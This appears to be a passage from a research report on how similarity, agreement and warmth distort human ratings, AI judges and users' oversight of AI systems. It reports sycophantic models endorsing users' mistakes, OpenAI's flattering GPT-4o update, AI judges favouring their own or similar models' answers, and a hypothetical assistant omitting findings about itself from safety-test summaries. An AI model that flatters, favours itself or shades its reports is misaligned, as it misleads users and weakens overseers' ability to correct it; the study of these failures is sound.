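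## How similarity enters ratings, rankings and training data

Someone who overrates a machine with human-like errors mostly harms her own decisions, but a rater who prefers an answer because it sounds like something she would say can also affect how AI systems are ranked and trained. There is evidence for each step from her choice to a trained model, though the evidence is weakest on whether resemblance influences her choice.

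### Adding similarity to the standard model

Developers commonly turn paired choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a quality score, and the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores. Similarity adds one more term:

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + bs))

Here q is how much better A is than B, and b is how much similarity sways the rater. The variable s is 1 if only A resembles her, −1 if only B does, and 0 if both or neither do. When b is 0, the model reduces to the ordinary one.

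Researchers do not seem to have measured b for ratings of AI answers, so the figures below are only an illustration. They use the odds of 1.83 to 1 that Malmendier and colleagues found for advice from similar people, which would make b about 0.604, the natural logarithm of 1.83. The last column uses a chess-style rating scale, common in rankings of AI systems, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A and B are equally good.

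| Raters | A wins | A's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| All resemble A | 64.7% | 105 points |
| 80% resemble A, 20% resemble B | 58.8% | 62 points |
| Half resemble A, half resemble B | 50% | 0 points |
| Half resemble B, but A adapts to every rater | 57.3% | 51 points |

In a balanced pool, the two groups' biases roughly cancel, but they cancel exactly only when the answers are equally good. If A were really 100 points better, a balanced pool would still rank it first, but by about 92 points, because the extra wins among raters like A would not quite make up for the wins lost among the others.

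An assistant that adapts to each rater resembles all of them, so balancing the pool of raters does not cancel its advantage. A rival whose fixed manner suits half the raters would have to be about 50 points better to draw level, and one that resembled none of them would have to be 105 points better. If the rival adapted equally well, neither would gain an advantage, but both developers would have put effort into resemblance that they could have put into accuracy.

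The true b could be much smaller, because the borrowed odds come from choices worth about 2 cents each, and a rater who checks the facts should be harder to sway. The value of b probably also depends on the kind of similarity. In the chatbot experiments, people trusted a model more when it shared their opinion, but speakers of African American English did not trust a model more when it used their dialect.

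### Who the raters are

Estimating b requires knowing who made each choice. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) point out that many collections of ratings come from narrow groups of crowdworkers or technology enthusiasts and include little information about the raters. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, asked about their backgrounds and values, and had them talk to 21 language models in late 2023. Each participant wrote an opening message, saw replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

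The rankings depended on who did the rating. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Some of this may be noise, since even random groups of 100 people often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best. The rankings also varied by topic. Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly when participants could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

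People from different backgrounds raised somewhat different subjects, which alone could make their ratings differ. But in one cluster of near-identical messages asking whether God exists, seven from religious participants and seven from irreligious ones, people still rated the replies differently. How the replies were written seems to account for some of the variation. Participants gave lower ratings to replies that included phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and even lower ratings to refusals. Together with length and formatting, these features explained only 6% of the variation in ratings.

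Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, the US population as a whole tended to be less satisfied than when a representative group of 100 chose. When 100 white Americans chose, the population as a whole was slightly more satisfied than with a representative group, but people who were not white were less satisfied.

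So the choice of raters affects which model ranks first. This does not show that raters favour models like themselves, because Kirk and colleagues did not measure how closely each reply resembled the person rating it. A model might get low ratings in Asia because it knows less about Asian countries, in which case the ratings would be deserved. The participants were also all English speakers, and the models are long out of date.

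### Agreement against truth

Raters may also reward an answer for agreeing with the person who asked the question. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues demonstrated sycophancy in several commercial assistants, and found in existing preference data that raters were more likely to prefer responses matching the user's views. That work dates from 2023. The pattern held after they accounted for truthfulness and other qualities, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, report. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on such ratings.)

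Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why a rater may prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief. The answer may seem kinder to the user, even if the rater does not share the belief, or she may share it and pick the answer that agrees with her. Only in the second case does the rater favour an informant who resembles her.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when people rate replies to their own messages than when someone else does the rating, because an independent rater will not always share the user's misconception. They did not test this. A fairly simple test would show how much of the problem comes from raters preferring replies that agree with what they wrote.

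Their paper is more definite about what happens once the bias is in the data. Training pushes the main model towards answers that score well with the reward model, the second model that predicts raters' choices, without letting it depart too far from its original behaviour. In an idealised version of this process, the adjusted model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(βr)

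where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes. Suppose the original model gives two equally good kinds of answer equally often, and the reward model has learned to score the kind that resembles the user 0.604 higher. With β at 1, training raises that kind from 50% of answers to 64.7%. With β at 5, it reaches 95%. A moderate preference among raters can therefore become a nearly universal habit in the model.

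Training has less sycophancy to amplify if the original model hardly ever endorses false beliefs. The share of comparisons in which raters prefer agreement also doesn't determine by itself whether training increases sycophancy. Suppose an answer that agrees with the user beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but loses to a tenth, much clearer correction 99% of the time. It wins more than half of all comparisons. Yet the reward model will score the corrections higher on average, because the average difference in score depends on the average log-odds, and the one large loss outweighs the nine small wins. Gentle training on these ratings would therefore make the model less sycophantic.

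Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour agreement with users. They added a user's mistake to factual questions, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the replies endorsing the mistake had the higher average score.

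These reward models favoured the truth on most questions, but on a large minority they favoured agreement with the user's mistake. The researchers then generated several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the selected reply more likely to endorse the mistake where the reward model favoured agreement, and more likely to correct it on the other questions. Companies' private reward models may be better or worse than these public ones, and the experiment cannot show whether the original raters shared the users' mistakes or were just being kind.

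### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

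OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Users' approval thus helped to train the model and later helped it pass testing. If people like being agreed with, both steps contain the same error, so testing cannot catch the error introduced in training. Trying the model on ten times as many users would have measured more precisely how much they liked it, without revealing the problem. A more varied group would not have helped much either, because a model that agrees with everybody is like the adaptive assistant in the last row of the table above. The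 testers who had doubts were useful because they judged the model by something other than whether they liked its replies.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and did not publish an experiment separating their effects. The episode is therefore good evidence that user approval can fail as a check on sycophancy, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up data caused the sycophancy.

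### When the rater's outlook is the information wanted

On some questions, a developer needs to know the rater's outlook. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave participants no rules about what makes a good reply, and encouraged them to raise subjects on which people disagree. There is no answer key for a question such as whether abortion is wrong. If a religious rater prefers the reply closer to her own view, she is telling the developer what she values, and her preference belongs in the quality term q. Treating it as bias would discard the information the developer asked for.

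That seems right for questions of value, but it makes the choice of raters matter more. If 80% of raters share one outlook, the score will mostly reflect that outlook, whatever the population thinks. A single ranking can also hide how much people disagree. In the PRISM data, even the model that Americans chose most often had only a 45% chance of coming first when a participant compared it with three others picked at random.

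Many contested questions also have factual parts. Two people may disagree about whether the minimum wage should rise because they have different values, but whether a particular rise reduced employment does not depend on those values. A rater who prefers the reply that gives her side's figure may be rewarding a mistake. People can also want things that are bad for them. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of people who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence of harm.

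Training may also fail to preserve the raters' outlook. Shapira and colleagues point out that a preference for agreement can favour users on both sides of an issue. A reward model trained on such ratings learns to reward agreement with whoever is asking. The resulting assistant might tell one user that abortion is plainly wrong and the next that it is plainly acceptable. Neither answer reflects what the raters as a group believe, which is a problem for anyone who defends the ratings as a record of what people value.

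### AI judges and similar mistakes

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also have AI models rate other models' answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, investigated whether such judges favour models that resemble them. They measured similarity by how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect:

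similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would, and higher values mean they tend to make the same mistakes. Two models that give different wrong answers count as disagreeing.

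Nine judge models marked answers from 39 models to thousands of hard exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this arose because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as right on 71% of questions and a large Llama model as right on 67%. When both took the same questions as a multiple-choice test, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

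Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to favour candidates like themselves, but it can arise without favouritism. A judge without an answer key has to compare each answer with the one it would have given, so it will mark a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one. This differs from a Pepsi drinker following another Pepsi drinker's choice of fund, because a shared taste in cola does not give them the same beliefs about funds.

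The same research suggests that a model can learn more from a model that is less like it. For each of 12 pairs of models, the researchers trained the stronger model on the weaker one's labels. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two differed more.

### Do AI judges favour their own answers?

Other experiments have tested whether a judge favours its own work, or anything connected with its name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries. Some models did not reliably identify themselves when queried through the programming interface, so the researchers could tell a model, truthfully or falsely, which system it was.

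In one scenario that Lehr and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a hospital asked for an opinion on the safety of a medical chatbot. When they told the model that it was ChatGPT, it rated a chatbot built on GPT at 4.77 out of 7 on average and one built on Gemini at 4.61. When they told it that it was Gemini, it rated the GPT chatbot at 4.57 and the Gemini chatbot at 5.12. In 20 of 24 such comparisons, which also covered job candidates and security software, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option linked to their assigned name.

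A preference that changes with the assigned name cannot be explained by real differences in quality. The rating gaps were mostly under a quarter of a point, but the models' ratings varied so little that the linked option would still score higher about 66% of the time. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased barely changed this.

Judges usually see two answers without being told which model wrote each. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the apparent self-preference in such cases is guesswork. A model that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, and will then often pick its own by chance. They therefore took cases where the judge's answer was the worse one and replaced it with another model's equally poor answer. They count as self-preference only how much more readily the judge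 chose its own poor answer than the other model's.

After this check, about half of the apparent cases of self-preference in data from four earlier studies were no longer statistically significant. The results for the Qwen2.5 model family on open-ended requests are especially interesting.

| Size of judge (billions of parameters) | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
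|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judges chose almost at random and did not favour their own answers. Larger judges chose their own worse answer less often, but self-preference accounted for a larger share of those choices. The result depends on a panel of three other AI models, which decided which answers were worse and may have had biases of its own.

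Yang, Hu and colleagues tested 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it.

The favouritism may extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that, among judges that handle images as well as text, models built on Qwen favoured one another in nine of 12 pairings. But in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters rate the same stories and found that judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. The size of the effect evidently depends on the models and the task.

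Self-preference could do the most harm where people still do better work than AI systems. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. On such tasks, an AI judge that favoured its own answers could reject better human work.

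An AI judge may also have to decide whether to rely on a person or a machine. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found that eight models from 2024 gave human experts higher trust ratings than algorithms. They then showed the models ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the more accurate one was the expert half the time and the algorithm half the time. When the task was to predict students' grades or whether offenders would reoffend, the models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time.

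A model's stated trust, like a person's, can be a poor guide to what it relies on. Similarity does not obviously explain the betting, because the models rated an "LLM agent", the description closest to themselves, as less trustworthy than a plain algorithm.

### How a judge's errors reach the human overseer

A person who relies on an AI judge may never look at the answers it approves. Suppose a model and a judge each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the judge approves the model's answer when it matches the judge's own. The number of wrong answers the judge approves is then the number of questions they both get wrong.

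| Mistakes in common | Answers approved | Approved but wrong | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (unrelated errors) | 68 | 4 | 6% |
| 15 (mostly shared errors) | 90 | 15 | 17% |

The judge is equally accurate in both cases. But when it shares most of the model's mistakes, it approves more answers, and an approved answer is nearly three times as likely to be wrong. The higher approval rate also makes the model look better, which gives the overseer less reason to check the answers herself. She takes on the judge's errors even if she is unlike both systems and doesn't like either of them.

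A second AI judge will help only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Such judges may be getting harder to find, since Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. The reviewer at the health information service has no pharmacist to ask, so she might sensibly ask another AI system to check the draft about the herbal supplement. If both systems learned the same false claim about blood thinners, the second will approve the draft, and she will become more confident in it.

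## Personalised assistants that act as friends

Many people take their questions to an assistant they have been talking to for months. If the reviewer at the health information service had one, it might know that she distrusts herbal medicine, and it might ask how her house move went before turning to the draft.

An assistant can seem like a friend because it remembers the user, writes warmly, talks about its own supposed tastes and feelings, adopts the user's opinions, or picks up each conversation where the last one ended. These features can occur separately, as when a system remembers its users but writes formally. Most experiments vary only one or two of the features, so a result about warmth may not hold for memory.

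*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, a third of whom had turned to AI for company, conversation or comfort within the previous year. Most of this use involved general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much the models behaved as if seeking a relationship with the user. Scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

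The argument that such assistants weaken oversight has four premises:

1. Personalising an assistant makes it seem more similar, more familiar or more likeable to the user.
2. The user then trusts it more than its accuracy justifies.
3. Personalising does not make the assistant accurate enough to deserve the extra trust, and may make it less accurate.
4. The user's judgment is part of oversight, through ratings, error reports, complaints and decisions about what to delegate.

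### Memory, warmth and liking

Kirk and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with the 2,028 people they had surveyed. Participants talked to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had life experiences and gradually disclosed more about themselves. The researchers also randomised whether the model had access to a participant's earlier conversations, and whether the conversations were about personal matters or UK politics.

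The table shows how much higher participants rated the relationship-seeking versions than the cold ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Reliance (such as acting on its advice) | +2.7 |
| Helpful | +0.2* |

\* Not reliably different from zero.

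Memory had much less effect. Participants clearly noticed it, but it did not make the model more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it moved the friend-or-tool rating by only 3 points. Relationship-seeking models also seemed more personalised even when they had no access to earlier conversations. Memory may matter more in other settings. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites a systematic review in which personalisation made users of healthcare chatbots more satisfied, perhaps because it is more useful for a chatbot to remember a patient's illness than a user's opinion of a tax.

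Participants preferred moderately relationship-seeking models to the most intense version. In the first session, the relationship-seeking models had an 11-point lead in how engaging they seemed, but by the twentieth the lead had fallen to 4 points. But participants' sadness at the end of conversations, a sign of attachment, grew over the month, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking models.

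The trial did not measure whether the model seemed similar to the participant. The best evidence on that comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), in which 38 US college students used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. Two models then explained ten political topics, with and without access to a student's conversations, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Access to the conversations made no reliable difference on average. But when a model could correctly infer a student's politics from them, the student rated its explanations 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to their own views on a four-point scale.

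An assistant can drift towards a user's opinions without being asked, as long as her conversations reveal them. This would probably make her trust it more, because Eder and colleagues found that people trust a chatbot more when it shares their opinion.

### From liking to accepting wrong answers

Users may like an assistant and say they trust it, but still reject its mistakes. The evidence on stated trust is much stronger than the evidence on whether people accept false answers.

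Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined being one person in a dispute from a Reddit forum, where other users had judged that person to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

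People who received the endorsing replies felt more in the right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, 1.5 in the second and 1 in the third. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right. Yet they rated the replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the first and third experiments they trusted the system's capability 6 to 8% more. Some described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

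If the forum's verdict was correct, then in the imagined disputes people trusted the worse advice more. A vote among Reddit users may be mistaken, though, and in the third experiment nobody independent judged who was at fault.

The first experiment also varied the style of the replies. A warm, human-like style had no reliable effect on how right participants felt or how highly they rated the quality of the reply, but agreement did. In the second experiment, participants trusted a reply less when the researchers said it came from an AI system than when they said it came from a person, but endorsement influenced them equally in both cases.

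*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and co-workers, reports similar results from three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people enjoyed the flattering chatbots because they felt validated, and the researchers concluded that people partly fail to notice the flattery.

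Political topics and personal disputes seldom have an agreed right answer, which makes it hard to test on them whether warmth leads people to accept errors. Such a test also has to vary the warmth of an answer without changing its content. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) came close to this. It gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of the answers were wrong. The chatbot was neutral with roughly half the participants. With the rest, it gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional words. Participants could search the web or consult other AI systems, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

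People agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was warm. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitude to chatbots, and some checked every answer while others checked none. The experiment probably understates the effect of warmth, because participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the warm one. But 199 people with three wrong answers each is not much data, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

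The two experiments on style may not conflict. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, people were judging a dispute from their own side and had a strong interest in the verdict, so a few friendly words probably mattered much less than being told they were right. Few participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues probably had a firm view about dolphins and mirrors. An overseer who lacks the knowledge to judge an answer herself is more like the second group.

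*Technological folie à deux* (2025), a review of chatbots and mental illness, found only limited direct evidence that a human-like manner makes people easier to persuade. It cites a study in which people's belief that a chatbot was intelligent predicted how much it influenced them better than their belief that it was conscious did. None of these experiments combined all the features of a friend. Kirk and colleagues studied people for a month, but participants reported their own reliance, and the study did not measure whether they accepted bad advice.

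### What warmth does to accuracy

Friendlier assistants can be less accurate, so extra trust in them can do harm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found this drop in accuracy in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with known answers.

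| Test | Rise in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| General trivia | 4.9 points |

The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, so these are large increases. After accounting for differences between models and tests, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 points on average. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the question included a user's mistaken belief, and to about 12 when the user mentioned being sad. Telling the model that the user felt close to it did not make the gap reliably larger.

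Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth was responsible. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, however, the warm models did about as well as the originals, apart from the smallest model on one test, so a developer who relied on such tests could easily miss the problem.

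The models were from 2024, and companies may use more careful training than the researchers did. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect. The experiment made the models equally warm to everybody, so it tested friendliness rather than adaptation to one person.

Jain and colleagues tested adaptation more directly. They gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts in which a Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and counted how often their replies did not suggest any fault on the writer's part. The models answered with no information about the user, with two weeks of a student's conversations, or with a short profile of the student drawn from those conversations.

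| Model | No fault suggested, without user information | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | none* |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | none* | none* |

\* No statistically significant change.

The profile affected three of the models more than the conversations did, even though it contained less information. This is probably because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which the models apparently treated as a reason to side with the user. Knowing the user did not account for all of the increase, since Gemini's rate also rose by 9 points when the researchers gave it long conversations unrelated to any student. GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the test, showed no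 reliable change, so the problem does not seem inevitable.

*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that a user's history can also distort a model's factual answers in ways that reinforce her misconceptions.

### When a friend gives better answers

Personal information can also help an assistant give the right answer. Suppose the patient who asked about the herbal supplement had not mentioned the blood thinner. A stranger would tell her the supplement is safe for most people, while an assistant that remembered her prescriptions could warn her. Tests such as general trivia cannot detect this benefit because the right answer is the same for everyone. Ibrahim and colleagues' results therefore show how much warmth reduces accuracy, but not how much memory may improve it.

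*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) provides some evidence that personalised messages can improve people's beliefs. People who received personalised replies from an AI system moved 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.1 points for a control group. But this difference reflects the effect of the whole system, so it does not show that personalisation itself helped.

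Developers may also be able to keep the benefits of personalisation while avoiding the factual errors it causes. *When Personalization Misleads* proposes a method that detects when personalisation is interfering with a factual answer and corrects it, while leaving other personalised answers unchanged. The role a developer gives the assistant may matter too. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared nine models with and without a description of the user, and found that the description's effect on their epistemic independence depended on their role.

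Good friends also tell each other unwelcome things, and warmth may make this easier to accept. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, agreeing with participants did less to raise their belief in the system's integrity when the reply was warm than when it was neutral, although the difference was barely significant. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which Sun and Wang found something similar when people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, agreement increased trust when the chatbot was less friendly.

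If that is right, a warm assistant risks less by contradicting its user than a cold one does. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They leave open whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

### Users as overseers

The fourth premise has direct support in the case of ratings, since people rated flattering replies higher and developers use such ratings, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect ratings after single conversations, when a relationship-seeking model is most appealing. A developer who asked again after a month would get less favourable ratings.

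Error reports and complaints depend on users noticing that something is wrong. Suppose a neutral assistant gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and users catch 20% of the errors. A warmer version gets 270 wrong, in line with the average increase that Ibrahim and colleagues found, and its users catch 14%. (Both catch rates are invented.)

| Assistant | Wrong answers | Errors users accept | Errors users catch |
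|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Warm | 270 | 232 | 38 |

The developer would receive slightly fewer complaints about the warm version, although its users had accepted 45% more wrong answers.

Deciding what to delegate is also a form of oversight, because a user who stops checking a task no longer oversees it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system for reviewing research literature, and 22 said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. The share was 30% among researchers and 44% among others, too small a difference to rely on in a group of this size. The system was not a companion, so these people were willing to stop checking without any friendship with it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery made people 13% more likely to say they would return to the same source for similar questions.

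Developers can find the faults that appear in their tests without depending on users. But they mostly test a model without any particular user's history, and the table of personal conflicts shows how much a profile can change some models' replies. The user may be the only person who ever sees what the assistant tells her, so her judgment matters more for a personalised assistant than for one that gives everybody the same answer.

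### Do faults become visible with time?

Using an assistant for a long time might protect people, because daily conversations give them many chances to learn where it goes wrong. Experiments by Jones and colleagues show that people can learn this quickly if they find out the right answers. In the first experiment, students got feedback after each conversation. The table shows how often they adopted the model's answer when it disagreed with theirs.

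| Model's record | First conversation | Fourth conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% |

Without feedback, the accurate model lost its advantage. The students trusted the model a good deal at first, and only evidence of mistakes reduced that trust. Leong and Zaki's financial advisors likewise benefited from a favourable first impression. Jones and colleagues also found from the conversations that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with winning a student over, although they did not assign tactics at random.

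In a later experiment with feedback, participants followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time, and a good record raised trust in AI advisors more than in human ones. That makes sense if the record is representative, but it is risky if an assistant builds its record on easy questions and the user then asks a hard one.

Even when students realised that a model was often wrong, they could not tell why. Those who had dealt with the always-wrong model thought it about equally likely that it was making honest mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. In fact, it had been told to mislead them. The difference matters to an overseer because a system that makes random mistakes needs different safeguards from one that is working against her.

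Evidence from ordinary use is weaker because it relies on self-reports. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that meeting false answers from AI systems had not changed their trust, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% a lot. Some of those who reported no change may have already expected errors. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed AI users three times and tentatively concluded that their trust may have drifted towards over-reliance on complex technical tasks. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users rated the relationship-seeking models about as helpful as the cold ones throughout the month, but the trial did not test whether users got better at spotting errors.

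A user seems to lose trust in an assistant's manner more easily than in its answers, because she can tell for herself when its jokes have become tiresome but needs another source to find out that its medical advice is wrong.

### People who judge a model they work with

Some of a developer's staff and some outside assessors use a model every day and also have to judge whether it is safe. None of the experiments above tested people in that position. The closest, by Jones and colleagues, tested students who had only five conversations each and were not responsible for the model's release, so what follows is inference.

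Assessors who also work with the model get excellent feedback on some tasks and hardly any on others. An assessor who writes software with the model learns within minutes whether the code runs. If she then asks it to summarise the records of its own safety tests, she may have no quick way of knowing what it left out. Its record with code is fair evidence that it can read the files correctly, but much weaker evidence that it will report what it finds about itself. Her trust may still carry over from coding to the summary, just as trust based on political agreement carried over to judgments about coloured shapes in the experiment by Marks and colleagues.

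An assistant with memory adds a further risk. Suppose the assessor has often told it that she thinks sabotage by AI systems is unlikely. When she asks it to weigh the evidence, its answer may lean towards her view because of what she has told it, and she could mistake that answer for an independent opinion.

Daily use has advantages over a short test. OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was off about the GPT-4o update, which the company's standard evaluations had not shown. People who understand AI systems may also be harder to mislead. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who knew more about chatbots answered correctly more often when the chatbot was wrong. However, these participants were members of the public answering trivia questions, and they had no colleagues who had built the chatbot.

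## Assessors who share a developer's culture

An assessor who works inside an AI developer spends her days with the people who built the model and learns much of what she knows about it from them. If she and they studied the same subjects, know the same people and worry about the same dangers, she may believe them too readily, even though nobody has offered her anything. James Kwak, a law professor, calls this kind of influence cultural capture, and used the idea to help explain why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks before the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

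### Identity, status and relationships

Regulatory capture means that an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry instead of the public. The traditional explanation is self-interest. Officials may take bribes, their agency may depend on the regulated firms for funds, or they may hope for a better-paid job at one of those firms. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that an industry can get the same result through "shared but not explicitly stated understandings about the world". He says this can happen because regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group (identity), look up to (status), or know socially (relationships).

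Kwak gives the example of an official who meets a lawyer for a Wall Street bank. The official may see her as one of his own because they went to the same law school (identity), look up to her because she earns several times as much (status), and meet her regularly because their children go to the same school (relationships). Any of these can occur without the others. Identity is a form of similarity, and relationships bring familiarity and often liking. Status is a separate cause, since people can defer to someone they neither resemble nor know.

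Kwak cites studies of group identity, status and relationships. Swiss officer trainees whom the army had assigned to platoons at random trusted members of their own platoon more than other trainees. People in a bargaining game made better offers to "stars", who they thought had done well in a trivia quiz, although the researchers had in effect picked the stars at random. Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the speed of the colleagues who sat behind them and could watch them work, but not if they rarely shared a shift. These studies measured whether people trusted others with money, how generous they were and how hard they worked. None measured how much weight an expert gives to a technical claim.

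An AI assessor can also have selfish reasons to be lenient with a developer. The developer may pay her, or her funders may own a stake in it. She may fear losing access to its models and records, or hope to work there one day. Any of these motives could produce the same lenient report as cultural capture, but the remedies differ. As Kwak points out, a regulator who sides with an industry for gain would switch sides for a better offer, whereas one who has absorbed its outlook may not know where her opinions came from. Self-interest and cultural capture can reinforce each other, because a regulator who believes the industry is doing good can more comfortably act in her own interest.

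### What happened in the banks

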